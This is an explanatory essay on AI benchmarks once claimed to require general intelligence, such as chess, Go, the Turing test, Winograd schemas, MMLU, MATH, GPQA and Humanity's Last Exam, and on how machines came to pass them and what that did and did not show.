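# Benchmarks said to require superintelligence and then beaten: the pattern and the case of ARC-AGI

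## What is being claimed when a test is said to require general intelligence?

Until 1997 chess served as a proxy for thinking, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, and many people assumed that a machine that could beat the world champion would have to be broadly intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, and the game lost much of its importance in arguments about machine intelligence.

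Since the 1950s, philosophers, computer scientists and journalists have named tasks they thought only a mind as broad as a human one could do, such as holding a conversation, translating, making sense of a photograph and driving a car. Machines now do all of these, but most observers did not conclude after each success that a machine had general intelligence. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what the original claim was.

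A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as an exam of 500 questions with an answer key. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. They can also use chess matches for this, though a match is not quite a benchmark because the opponent's moves differ each time.

Benchmarks can become less useful over time through saturation or contamination, and either can occur without the other. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. If the best three models score 96, 97 and 97 percent, and a few percent of the answers in the key are wrong, their ranking means little. A benchmark is contaminated when its test items, or close relatives of them, are in a model's training data. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, which can easily include a question that somebody posted with its answer. A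 correct answer may then show only that the model remembers it.

General intelligence is roughly the ability to learn and do as wide a range of tasks as a human can, though more precise definitions disagree with each other. When a machine has it, it is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many of the claims are older than that term, which the physicist Mark Gubrud introduced in 1997, according to Scientific American. It became popular only in the 2000s. Earlier writers said "thinking", "human-level intelligence" or "strong AI".

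Superintelligence is a much higher bar, meaning intelligence well beyond that of the best humans in nearly every field. An earlier version of the idea is the statistician I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine", which, in a passage that Gizmodo reprints, "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine interested Good because he reasoned that, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

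### Sufficiency and necessity

Write P(x) for "system x passes the test" and G(x) for "system x is generally intelligent". Someone who calls a task a test of general intelligence may mean either of these:

- **Sufficiency claim:** for every x, if P(x) then G(x). Any system that passes must be generally intelligent.
- **Necessity claim:** for every x, if G(x) then P(x). Any generally intelligent system would pass, so failing shows a lack.

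"Chess requires general intelligence" is the sufficiency claim, because it implies that playing chess well enough is sufficient to show general intelligence. The everyday wording is easy to mistake for the necessity claim because it makes general intelligence necessary for chess.

Playing a full game of chess without breaking the rules is a very modest test. A simple chess program can pass it and do nothing else. That one program is enough to refute the sufficiency claim, which covers every system that passes. It does not count against the necessity claim, because only a generally intelligent system that could not play a legal game would do that, and the chess program is not generally intelligent.

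If the test instead requires beating the world champion, the necessity claim also fails, because nearly all people are generally intelligent and nearly all of them would lose. A very hard test is therefore a poor candidate for a necessity claim. An easy test is a better one, because if any ordinary person can do something that a machine cannot, the machine plainly lacks something that people have.

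The reasoning about the cheap chess program also applies to the famous victories. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* describes Deep Blue, the quiz program Watson and the Go program AlphaGo as highly specialized, single-purpose machines. Each is a counterexample to the claim that winning at its game is enough to show general intelligence. A defender of such a claim can still narrow what counts as a pass, for example by admitting only systems not built for that game. But that is a different claim, and it is more convincing if made before the machine wins.

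There is also a weaker claim, that a test is a useful sign of progress. It tolerates exceptions, and it turns on how much more often general systems would pass than narrow ones. Suppose that 90 percent of general systems would pass some test and only 1 percent of narrow ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is general by 90. Suppose next that engineers spend ten years building narrow systems for exactly this test, until half of those systems pass. A pass now multiplies the odds by 1.8. The test has not changed at all, and it has lost nearly all its value as a sign. (The numbers are invented; nobody has measured such rates.)

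Bailey, in *Reframing the "AI Effect"*, rejects even the weaker claim for cases like chess. Bailey argues that people expected chess to need a strong AI because humans draw on many different abilities when they play, and a machine seemed to need them all. Then a weak AI, one with a narrowly defined task, succeeded. Bailey concludes that chess only moved from the list of problems that seem to need strong AI to the list of problems that weak AI can solve, which implies nothing about progress towards strong AI. The argument is persuasive for Deep Blue. It has less force for a language model that passes tests in law, medicine, translation and programming with the same set of weights, because the chess machine lacked that breadth.

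### "AI-complete" problems

Computer scientists call tasks that seem to need general intelligence AI-complete. LessWrong's *AI-complete* defines the term as "equivalent to creating" AGI. Equivalence runs in both directions, so on this reading the label makes both the necessity claim and the sufficiency claim. An older definition makes only the necessity claim. The 1991 Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang quoted at length in Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, applies the word to problems whose solution presupposes "the synthesis of a human-level intelligence". It also calls such problems "just too hard". Its two examples are seeing and using natural language as well as a human does.

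The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo is usually credited with coining the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s, though the evidence is thin. Yampolskiy (2012) relies on an online encyclopedia for this attribution. An early use in print is a footnote in *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (Mallery, 1994), a paper that goes back to a 1988 conference. In it, Mallery thanks Montalvo, among many others, for conversations. He calls natural language processing AI-complete because fully solving it requires fully solving artificial intelligence. He adds that a series of ever more sophisticated language systems would come before that full solution, a point that later users of the term tended to drop. Mallery thus left room for machines that handle a great deal of language without being generally intelligent.

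The term is modeled on "NP-complete", from the theory of computation. NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly convert every other problem in NP into it, so that a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving them all. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

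Yampolskiy tries to make the analogy exact. The starting point is a "Human Oracle", an imaginary function that can compute whatever any human mind can compute. Call the set of problems that it can solve A. A problem C is then AI-complete if

1. C is in A, and
2. a polynomial-time procedure can convert every problem in A into C.

The first problem to qualify is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The proof is that the judge can pose any problem a human can solve as a question and read the solution off the machine's reply. On Yampolskiy's account, chess fails the second condition because a starting position on a standard board can encode only a limited amount of information, so an arbitrary question can't be posed as a chess problem. This argument is more a heuristic than a proof, but it gives a reason other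 than hindsight why chess was a bad place to look for general intelligence.

The formal result covers much less than it seems to. It concerns a Turing test in which the judge may ask anything and the machine must always answer as well as a human would. A machine that could do that could, almost by definition, do whatever a human can do in text. A real test only samples this ability, through a few minutes of conversation or a few hundred questions. Yampolskiy runs into this difference with question answering, which he classes as AI-complete only if questions may refer back to earlier ones. He concedes that without that condition, machines such as Watson could already solve the problem. Language understanding may therefore well be AI-complete even though no existing benchmark of it is.

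In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who were working on computer security, added a definition to the same literature that doesn't refer to general intelligence. They called an AI problem hard if no current program could solve it at a given success rate within a given time and the AI community agreed that it was hard. A problem stops being hard in this sense once a program meets that standard. In conversation, people probably used "AI-complete" in a way closer to this, to describe what programs could not yet do. Such a description can be true when someone makes it without predicting how the problem will be solved.

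### The word "superintelligent"

In a well-known description of the pattern, Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, wrote that people would once have reserved driving, chess and the television quiz *Jeopardy!* for a "superintelligent AI", which is a stronger requirement than general intelligence. After machines had done these things, he wrote, the same achievements looked "obviously mechanical". Bailey quotes the passage from Kelly's October 2014 article in *Wired*, which Wladawsky-Berger (2014) identifies as *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World*.

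The first half of Kelly's sentence cannot be right if read strictly, because millions of people of ordinary intelligence drive to work, so driving does not take an intellect beyond the best humans in nearly every field. Kelly also names nobody who said it and reports only what people *would have* said. The word was probably used loosely. Bailey treats "superintelligent AI" and "strong AI" as two names for a machine of human-level intelligence or greater. Kelly later argued, in an essay that The New Atlantis summarizes, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension.

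Most documented claims were about general intelligence or "thinking", and "superintelligence" is largely a later paraphrase. Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 prediction about chess programs referred to general intelligence, as did the entries on AI-complete tasks in the 1992 *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, which Yampolskiy reproduces. On language, the encyclopedia stated that "a complete Natural Language system will also be a complete Intelligent system", a sufficiency claim that depends heavily on what "complete" means. On vision, it stated that "correct interpretation implies general intelligence", provided that "interpreting" is taken broadly enough. It described knowledge representation and reasoning together as "both necessary and sufficient for producing general intelligence".

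Deep Blue refutes the sufficiency claim whether the claim is about general intelligence or superintelligence, because it was not generally intelligent and so could not have been superintelligent. But the paraphrase makes the original claim look more foolish. In 1979 it was reasonable to guess that a champion chess program would need general intelligence. It would have been strange to expect such a program to exceed all human intellect, and there is little sign that serious writers did.

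### Which general intelligence?

Even the modest version is incomplete, because G(x) has no agreed meaning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts current definitions of AGI by what each counts as an achievement. Four families of definitions matter most for tests.

Performance definitions compare a system with people on cognitive tasks. Economic definitions compare them on work, as in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Psychometric definitions draw on the study of human mental abilities. One proposal, by 33 authors, uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human cognition into broad abilities, and requires a machine to match the versatility of a well-educated adult across them. Skill-acquisition definitions follow François Chollet, the creator of the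 ARC-AGI puzzles, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills.

Suppose a model scores 90 percent on a hard professional exam on which educated adults average 70. On a performance definition, this is direct evidence of general intelligence, and enough similar results would settle the matter. On an economic definition it is weak evidence, because passing the exam doesn't show that the model can do the job it qualifies people for. A psychometrician would credit the model with knowledge and perhaps reasoning, then look at its other abilities. "A Definition of AGI" found a "jagged" profile in the models it assessed. They were strong in knowledge-heavy areas but critically weak in storing long-term memories, a weakness that no exam result makes up for. On Chollet's view, the score's significance depends on how much practice went into it. If the model had trained on a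 million similar questions, the score would be little evidence of intelligence.

Aguilera Briones applied the same exercise to a real claim, that generative systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The systems qualified as AGI only under the performance family of definitions. They did not qualify under the psychometric and skill-acquisition families, and the economic family could not be applied without evidence that they were replacing labor. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the individual verdicts may well have changed. The reason for the split would still apply, because the families measure different quantities and a system can be high on one and low on another.

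Such disputes can continue even as models become more capable. Aguilera Briones observes that when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence. The answer now has financial consequences. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. If the panel follows the wording of OpenAI's charter, it cannot decide the question from an exam or puzzle score alone.

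## Which older tests carried that claim, and how were they passed?

### Chess

In the 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote one of the first chess programs. They argued in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Their program, NSS, tried to choose moves roughly as people do, by closely examining a few promising ones. It played badly, and *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) recounts that a ten-year-old beginner beat it.

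Others made the claim without a hedge like "would seem to". Hoekenga quotes Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1989, just after he had won two games against a predecessor of Deep Blue. Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and "write the best plays", which he thought impossible.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, gave the claim its best-known form in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He wrote that programs might one day beat everyone at chess, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence" rather than just chess programs. They would have moods of their own, and one might turn down a game by saying "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He reasoned that real intelligence depends on an ability to "jump out of the system", to step back from a task and consider it from outside, and that a program with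 this ability would not stay limited to chess. He presented these views as speculation and said they might change.

In 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described two kinds of chess program. A "Type A" program examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth, while a "Type B" program uses rules of thumb to pick out a few lines worth examining. Shannon thought Type A impractical, because three moves by each side already lead to about a billion positions. Deep Blue was nevertheless largely a Type A program, with some Type B features and hardware vastly faster than any available in 1950.

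Its search used a procedure called minimax. The program works through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on, then scores each position at the end. It assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the program can play A or B. After A, the opponent's two replies lead to scores of 3 and 5, so A is worth 3. After B, the first reply that the program examines leads to a score of 1. B can then be worth at most 1, less than A, so the program can drop it without examining the other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the result. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it reduces Shannon's billion positions to about 63,000.

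Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips and examined 200 million positions a second on average. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts the human rate at two a second. To score a position, the machine weighed up to 8,000 features, most of which IBM's engineers had programmed by hand with advice from grandmasters. For example, a rook on an open file raised the score, but by less if an enemy pawn blocked it. Deep Blue also had a book of 4,000 opening positions and a database of every possible ending with five or fewer pieces.

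In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Kasparov but lost the match 4 to 2. It won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. The second game of the rematch unsettled Kasparov most. He offered a pawn that he expected any computer to take, but Deep Blue ignored it and kept attacking. He resigned, and learned the next day that he could have forced a draw. He later hinted that a human had intervened, but there was no real evidence of this.

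Hofstadter gave up his claim in February 1996, when Deep Blue had won one game against Kasparov but lost the match. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't", he said in a New York Times report that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He added that Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking, as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. He had once counted chess, music and literature as creative pursuits. He now dropped chess but kept music and literature, which he said required a soul. His 1997 symposia at Stanford University examined whether programs for Go, language, music and humor reproduced human thought or got similar results with tricks. Ten years later he said he would not have predicted that "a rather boring kind of chess program architecture" would defeat the champion.

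Simon reacted differently. He admitted in the same 1996 report that he had not understood that brute force would bring computers level with people, but he still called what Deep Blue did thinking, because it discarded useless possibilities as well as calculating fast. He went further after the rematch, in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), which published a grandmaster's view beside one by Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata. They pointed out that after pruning, Deep Blue had only four or five continuations to consider at each step. Doubling its speed between the matches therefore let it look less than one extra move ahead (about half a move by one side, since log 2 / log 4.5 ≈ 0.46). Yet grandmasters saw a real change in its play, which Simon and Munakata attributed to better chess knowledge, of kinds that human players also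 have.

This explains the improvement from 1996 to 1997 well, but it gives less support to the idea that a chess machine would reveal the core of human intellect. By Simon and Munakata's own figures, Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in three minutes (36 billion at the average speed Hoekenga gives), while a human player almost never considers more than 1,000 branches. They also conceded that Deep Blue's designers had not meant it to imitate a human.

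Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote after the 1996 match that events had "thoroughly disproved" Hofstadter's prediction. His *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* lists elementary questions that Deep Blue could not answer, such as whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. Davis nonetheless thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had won the match by stepping outside the game, finding and exploiting the machine's weaknesses. Davis allowed that a later program might overcome this advantage in chess, as one did the following year. But he held that a reasoner that could abstract would still be far more adaptable than one that could not.

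Some people had never accepted the claim. Washington Monthly's *Man vs Machine* (2003) reports that the linguist Noam Chomsky found a computer's victory over a grandmaster about as interesting as a bulldozer's victory in Olympic weightlifting. The philosopher John Searle likened Deep Blue to a pocket calculator and called chess mathematically trivial, because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. Dreyfus, the philosopher who had publicized the ten-year-old's win over NSS, said on television the day after the rematch that it had no bearing on whether computers would become intelligent in the way people are. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", described the result in *AI as Sport* (1997) as the end of a 22-year engineering effort and a major sporting event.

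Not all experts had foreseen the victory and discounted it in advance. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits telling an introductory AI class a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. According to Hoekenga, McDermott thought Deep Blue "a little bit intelligent", which was an unusual thing to say that month.

### Go

After the first Kasparov match, the forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Positions are also harder to score. A chess program can start by counting the pieces, but a Go stone has no fixed value, and its worth may depend on a fight that begins fifty moves later on the other side of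 the board.

In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and that it might take even longer. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, considered brute-force search worthless for the game and thought a program would have to "play smart like a person". According to ChessBase's *Forget chess*, Fotland expected a strong Go program to teach researchers more about human-like thinking than a chess program had, and the engineer Daniel Hillis thought Go might do for the study of intuition what chess had done for the study of logic. These claims are weaker than Hofstadter's because none of the three men said that a winning program would be generally intelligent. Hut estimated how long it would take, and Fotland and Hillis described the kind of ability the game would need.

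ChessBase's own writers disagreed about the method and thought a brute-force solution was far more likely to come first, as it had in chess. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, predicted in 2007 that brute force would produce a champion Go machine within ten years.

Hsu was right about the date. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. It then beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then ranked first, in May 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. This took nineteen years rather than the predicted hundred.

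David Silver and colleagues described the method in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). They first trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's next move 57 percent of the time. Then they had versions of this "policy network" play each other and adjusted the weights to favor moves that led to wins. They used such games to train a second network, the "value network", to estimate who would win based on the position alone, so no programmer had to define what makes a position good.

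During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks with a search that concentrates on promising lines. At each step down the tree of possible moves, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the move's average result in the search so far, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose two moves have equal Q. One has P = 0.4 and seven earlier visits, so P/(1 + N) is 0.4/8 = 0.05. The other has P = 0.1 and no visits, which gives 0.1, so the search tries it next. The search therefore tries moves with a high P early, but keeps favoring them only if they lead to good results.

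AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Fotland was therefore closer to the truth than ChessBase, because learned pattern recognition achieved most of what brute force could not. But AlphaGo still didn't play quite like a person. In the second game against Lee, it played the now famous move 37, which its policy network had estimated a human would play with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Lowry (2021) reports in *When Moore's Law Killed Chess* that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself and overtook the original after 36 hours.

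If "intuition" means judging a position well without calculating it through, AlphaGo had some. That makes it a better example than Deep Blue for people who say a machine met the challenge as posed. But it could play only Go, and Lowry concludes, as critics had in 1997, that expertise at a game had not brought the human-like intelligence researchers hoped for. *A very short history of some times we solved AI* (Togelius, 2020) includes AlphaGo in a satirical list of breakthroughs, each followed by another hard task as the new target.

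### Conversation

A conversation can turn to any subject, so a conversational test seems much harder for a specialized machine to pass. Alan Turing relied on this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with an "imitation game", the original form of the Turing test. A hidden person tries to help the judge, called the interrogator, and a hidden machine tries to mislead. In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and the solution to a chess ending. The hidden witness takes half a minute over the sum and gets it wrong, as a person might.

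Turing did not make the necessity claim. He accepted that a machine might do something that should be called thinking and still fail his test because it was too unlike human thinking. He thought this was no objection as long as some machine could pass. He also predicted that around 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. Later organizers often treated this prediction as a pass mark.

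For decades no program came close to passing Turing's test. In 1991 the first contest for the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the test, had ten judges converse with ten hidden partners, six of them programs. The organizers limited each conversation to one topic because they had realized that no program could pass an unrestricted test. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman persuaded a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human. Its persona was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge.

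The first convincing pass of the Turing test came in 2025. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, kept Turing's three-party form and registered their design in advance. Each interrogator chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online research platform, played 1,023 games. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would be judged human in 50 percent of its games.

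| System | Instructions | Games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA (1960s) | fixed rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | without persona | 21% |

The persona consisted of written instructions to act as a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With it, GPT-4.5 won significantly more often than the people it competed against. Interrogators identified it correctly only 27 percent of the time, far below the 70 percent in Turing's forecast. Without the persona, the same model won about half as often. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, won nearly a quarter of its games, so some success in this test reflects the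 interrogators more than the machine.

Many interrogators made small talk, which is easy for a language model, and the conversations lasted only five minutes. A skilled questioner with an hour would be much harder to fool. But a three-party test is harder for a machine than a one-on-one test, because the judge can always compare the machine with a real person. GPT-4.5 passed by a wide margin under the standard in Turing's own forecast.

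The result made headlines, but few people concluded that GPT-4.5 was a thinking being. Jones and Bergen didn't either, and described the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness and only indirectly of intelligence. In their view, Turing saw intelligence as the main obstacle to passing for human, but other differences came to matter more as machines improved. The persona results support this view, because the instructions about slang and shyness doubled the model's win rate without giving it any new ability to reason. Turing also forecast that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", but that half of his forecast has been less accurate.

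### Pronoun puzzles

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, disliked the amount of deception in Turing's game. In 2011 he proposed a test with right answers, the Winograd schema challenge. It takes its name from Terry Winograd, who had used a sentence of this kind in 1972. Here is a typical pair:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too *big*. What is too big?
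- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too *small*. What is too small?

The answer is the trophy in one sentence and the suitcase in the other. Grammatically, "it" could refer to either noun in both sentences, so a reader has to know that a thing fits inside a container only if it is smaller than the container. Because changing one word reverses the answer, a program that always picks the first noun, or the noun closest to the pronoun, gets exactly half of such questions right.

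Levesque developed the proposal in a 2012 paper with Leora Morgenstern and Ernest Davis. They claimed that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was, with very high probability, "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". This is the sufficiency claim, qualified only by "with very high probability".

"The Winograd Schema Challenge" also aimed to exclude questions that a program could answer by counting words in a large body of text. One of its examples of a bad question says that some women stopped taking pills because *they* were pregnant, or because *they* were carcinogenic. A program can tell what "they" refers to just by knowing that "pregnant" goes with women and "carcinogenic" with pills. In another, a racecar zooms past a school bus because *it* was going so fast, and a program can pick the racecar because "fast" appears near "racecar"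 more often than near "school bus".

In a 2016 competition that offered $25,000 for human-level performance on the test, the best program scored only 58 percent. Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le showed in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018) that a language model could take the test without being taught anything about pronouns. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate, giving "the trophy is too big" and "the suitcase is too big", and had the model compute which version was more probable as English text. This method scored 63.7 percent on a standard set of 273 questions. Larger models immediately did better, and in 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1 percent with a model they had trained further on tens of thousands of similar questions.

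It was unclear whether these models had acquired common sense or found the kind of shortcut that Levesque's team had tried to exclude. One suspicion was contamination, because the questions had been on the web for years. When OpenAI researchers tested GPT-3 in 2020, it scored above 88 percent, and they found 132 of the schemas in its training data. But its score was only 2.6 percent lower on the questions they had not flagged, so memorized answers could explain only a small part of its result.

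The more serious objection is that models could answer some questions by word association. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that 37 of the 273 questions had the same flaw as the racecar question, despite the care taken in writing them. Sakaguchi and colleagues built a new set of about 44,000 questions, WinoGrande, and used an algorithm to remove those that a model could answer from superficial patterns. The best systems scored between 59 and 79 percent, depending on how much training data they got, and people scored 94 percent. *Back to Square One* (2021), by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right. With this scoring and other controls, popular language models without special training did no better than chance.

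So the 90 percent score from 2019 overstated what those models could do, but later models don't necessarily rely on the same tricks. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on WinoGrande, a set of questions chosen to defeat simple association, after seeing only a handful of examples. The dispute is best understood as being about the models of 2018 to 2021, when scores on the original set rose faster than the ability it was supposed to measure.

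In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis, Morgenstern, Vid Kocijan and others accepted that programs had beaten the test but maintained that common-sense reasoning remained unsolved. The "very high probability" claimed in 2012 had been far too high.

### Routes that the proponents missed

In each case a machine succeeded by a method that the people behind the test had either not considered or dismissed. Shannon described brute-force chess and judged it impractical. Fotland was right that Go needed something like a player's eye for a position, but neither he nor Hut foresaw that a network could acquire one from millions of positions in recorded games and then from playing itself. Turing came closest when he suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, though he had in mind something like a course of teaching, not predicting the next word across a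 large part of the web. Levesque's team saw that a machine might answer from word statistics but expected careful wording to prevent this.

All of them reasoned from how people do the task, a habit that Bailey blames for the claim about chess. Engineers who kept looking found other ways to do it. Language models are harder to judge than Deep Blue because the ones that passed for human in conversation could also resolve pronouns, write programs and translate. Their success refutes the claim that a task requires general intelligence only if we assume they lack it.

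## What happened to the exams and mathematics problems set for language models?

By 2020, models were reaching human scores on new language tests in about a year. They did so on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, and then on SuperGLUE, its harder replacement. Researchers turned to exams written for people, and later commissioned questions that most people could not answer. They rarely said that passing would require general intelligence, and over time they became more careful to say that it would not.

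### MMLU and MATH

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test, now known as MMLU, of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The questions came mostly from practice exams and course material that anyone could find online. One uses made-up units, where 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and asks how many daps equal 42 baps. The answer is 40, because 42 baps equal 70 yaps. Another asks whether an encyclopedia salesman who ignored a warning sign can claim damages after a buried explosive injured him.

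The best system in 2020 scored 48.9 percent, and random guessing would score 25. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at about 89.8 percent. That figure combines strong test-takers from many fields, so hardly any single person would reach it. The researchers said a high score would take "extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability", which is much less than general intelligence. They also expected the test's breadth to make it an "enduring and informative goalpost".

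The MMLU benchmark lasted about four years. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022) reported that DeepMind's model Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent, already above the 63.4 percent that forecasters had predicted for June 2023. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in March 2023. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 reached 92.3 percent. It was the company's first reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. By then, errors in the answer key were starting to limit scores. Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of the questions in 2024 and estimated that about 6.5 percent contained errors.

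The same group expected mathematics problems to stay hard for longer. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presented 12,500 problems from high school competitions. In an easy one, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the task is to count the different pairs he can choose. The answer is seven, because he can choose two yellows or any of six pairs of different colors. On a sample of 20 problems, a doctoral student who disliked mathematics got 40 percent and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90 percent. The models got between 3.0 and 6.9 percent.

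Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that bigger models would help much. A model with 0.1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 5.4 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 6.9 percent, a gain of about 1.3 points per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40 percent would take another 26 tenfold increases, which agrees with their estimate of around 10^35 parameters. They called this impractical and said that real progress would probably need new algorithms.

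Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva scored 50.3 percent with 540 billion parameters. Google had trained it further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva wrote out its solutions step by step, made many attempts at each problem and gave the most common answer. In 2021, writing out the steps first had lowered models' scores. The prediction applied only if the trend continued, and methods of the kind that Hendrycks and colleagues had asked for helped to break the trend. They had not expected those methods to arrive so soon or such simple ones to be enough.

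Forecasters also underestimated progress. Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on both tests, organized a forecasting contest in 2021. Its central forecasts for MATH scores were 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. Steinhardt wrote at the time that such fast progress seemed wild to him. Minerva nearly reached the score forecast for 2025 three years early, and o1 scored 94.8 percent in September 2024.

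### Questions for specialists

GPQA (2023) raised the difficulty to graduate level, with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A typical chemistry question describes a series of reactions and asks for the product. David Rein and colleagues wrote the questions to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes their results: skilled people from other fields got 34 percent right, even with web access and an average of over half an hour per question. Specialists who had a doctorate in the subject, or were working towards one, got 65 percent. GPT-4 got 39 percent on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions.

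Rein and colleagues built GPQA to study how people can supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have, which required questions whose answers most people cannot check. They did not intend it to detect general intelligence. When o1 scored 78 percent on Diamond in 2024, above the roughly 70 percent scored by experts OpenAI had recruited, the company said that this did not make the model more capable than a PhD in all respects. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94.3 percent in February 2026.

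The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, the most boldly named of these tests, in January 2025. *SCOPE* (2025) describes the exam's 2,500 questions as calibrated to challenge even specialists. Their subjects range from topology to linguistics, and one question is how many pairs of tendons a certain small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

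*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) claims less than its title suggests. It presents the test as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", where "closed-ended" means that each question has one known answer. But it also says that a high score alone would not show artificial general intelligence or an ability to do research independently, and that models could plausibly pass 50 percent by the end of 2025.

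The leading models scored under 10 percent at first. *ReThinker* (2026) reports about 25 percent for Grok-4, which xAI released in July 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4 percent without tools in February 2026, months before much stronger models came out that autumn. The 50 percent forecast therefore slightly overestimated how fast models working without tools would improve, which is unusual in this history.

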